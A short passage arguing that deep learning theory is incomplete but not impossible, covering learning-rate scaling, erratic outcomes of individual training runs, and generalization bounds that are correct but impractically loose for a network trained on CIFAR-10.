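It is hard to dispute that no adequate theory exists yet. Even Simon and colleagues, who are as optimistic as anyone, say that builders found most of their methods by trial and error and that nobody can explain why some training methods, such as Adam, work better than others for language models. But the lack of theory is temporary, and theory already covers a few things, such as how to adjust a learning rate for a network's width.

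The claim that no theory is possible is much bolder, and anyone who makes it must specify what can't be predicted. It is already false for the average loss of a familiar design. It may be true for the exact weights of one run, or for which side of a fractal border a run falls on, in the sense that the only way to find out is to run the training. Stein and Raidl give reasons to expect more cases of this kind but don't show that these cases include the things builders most want to know. Showing that would require finding a useful quantity that stays erratic even when averaged over many runs and measured in every sensible way.

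A theory can also be correct but impractical. The training program exactly describes how the weights will change, but a team has to carry out the run to get a prediction from it. The older theory's guarantee is also correct. But for the network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it would need about 7.3 billion labelled pictures to limit the gap to 5 points, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training.
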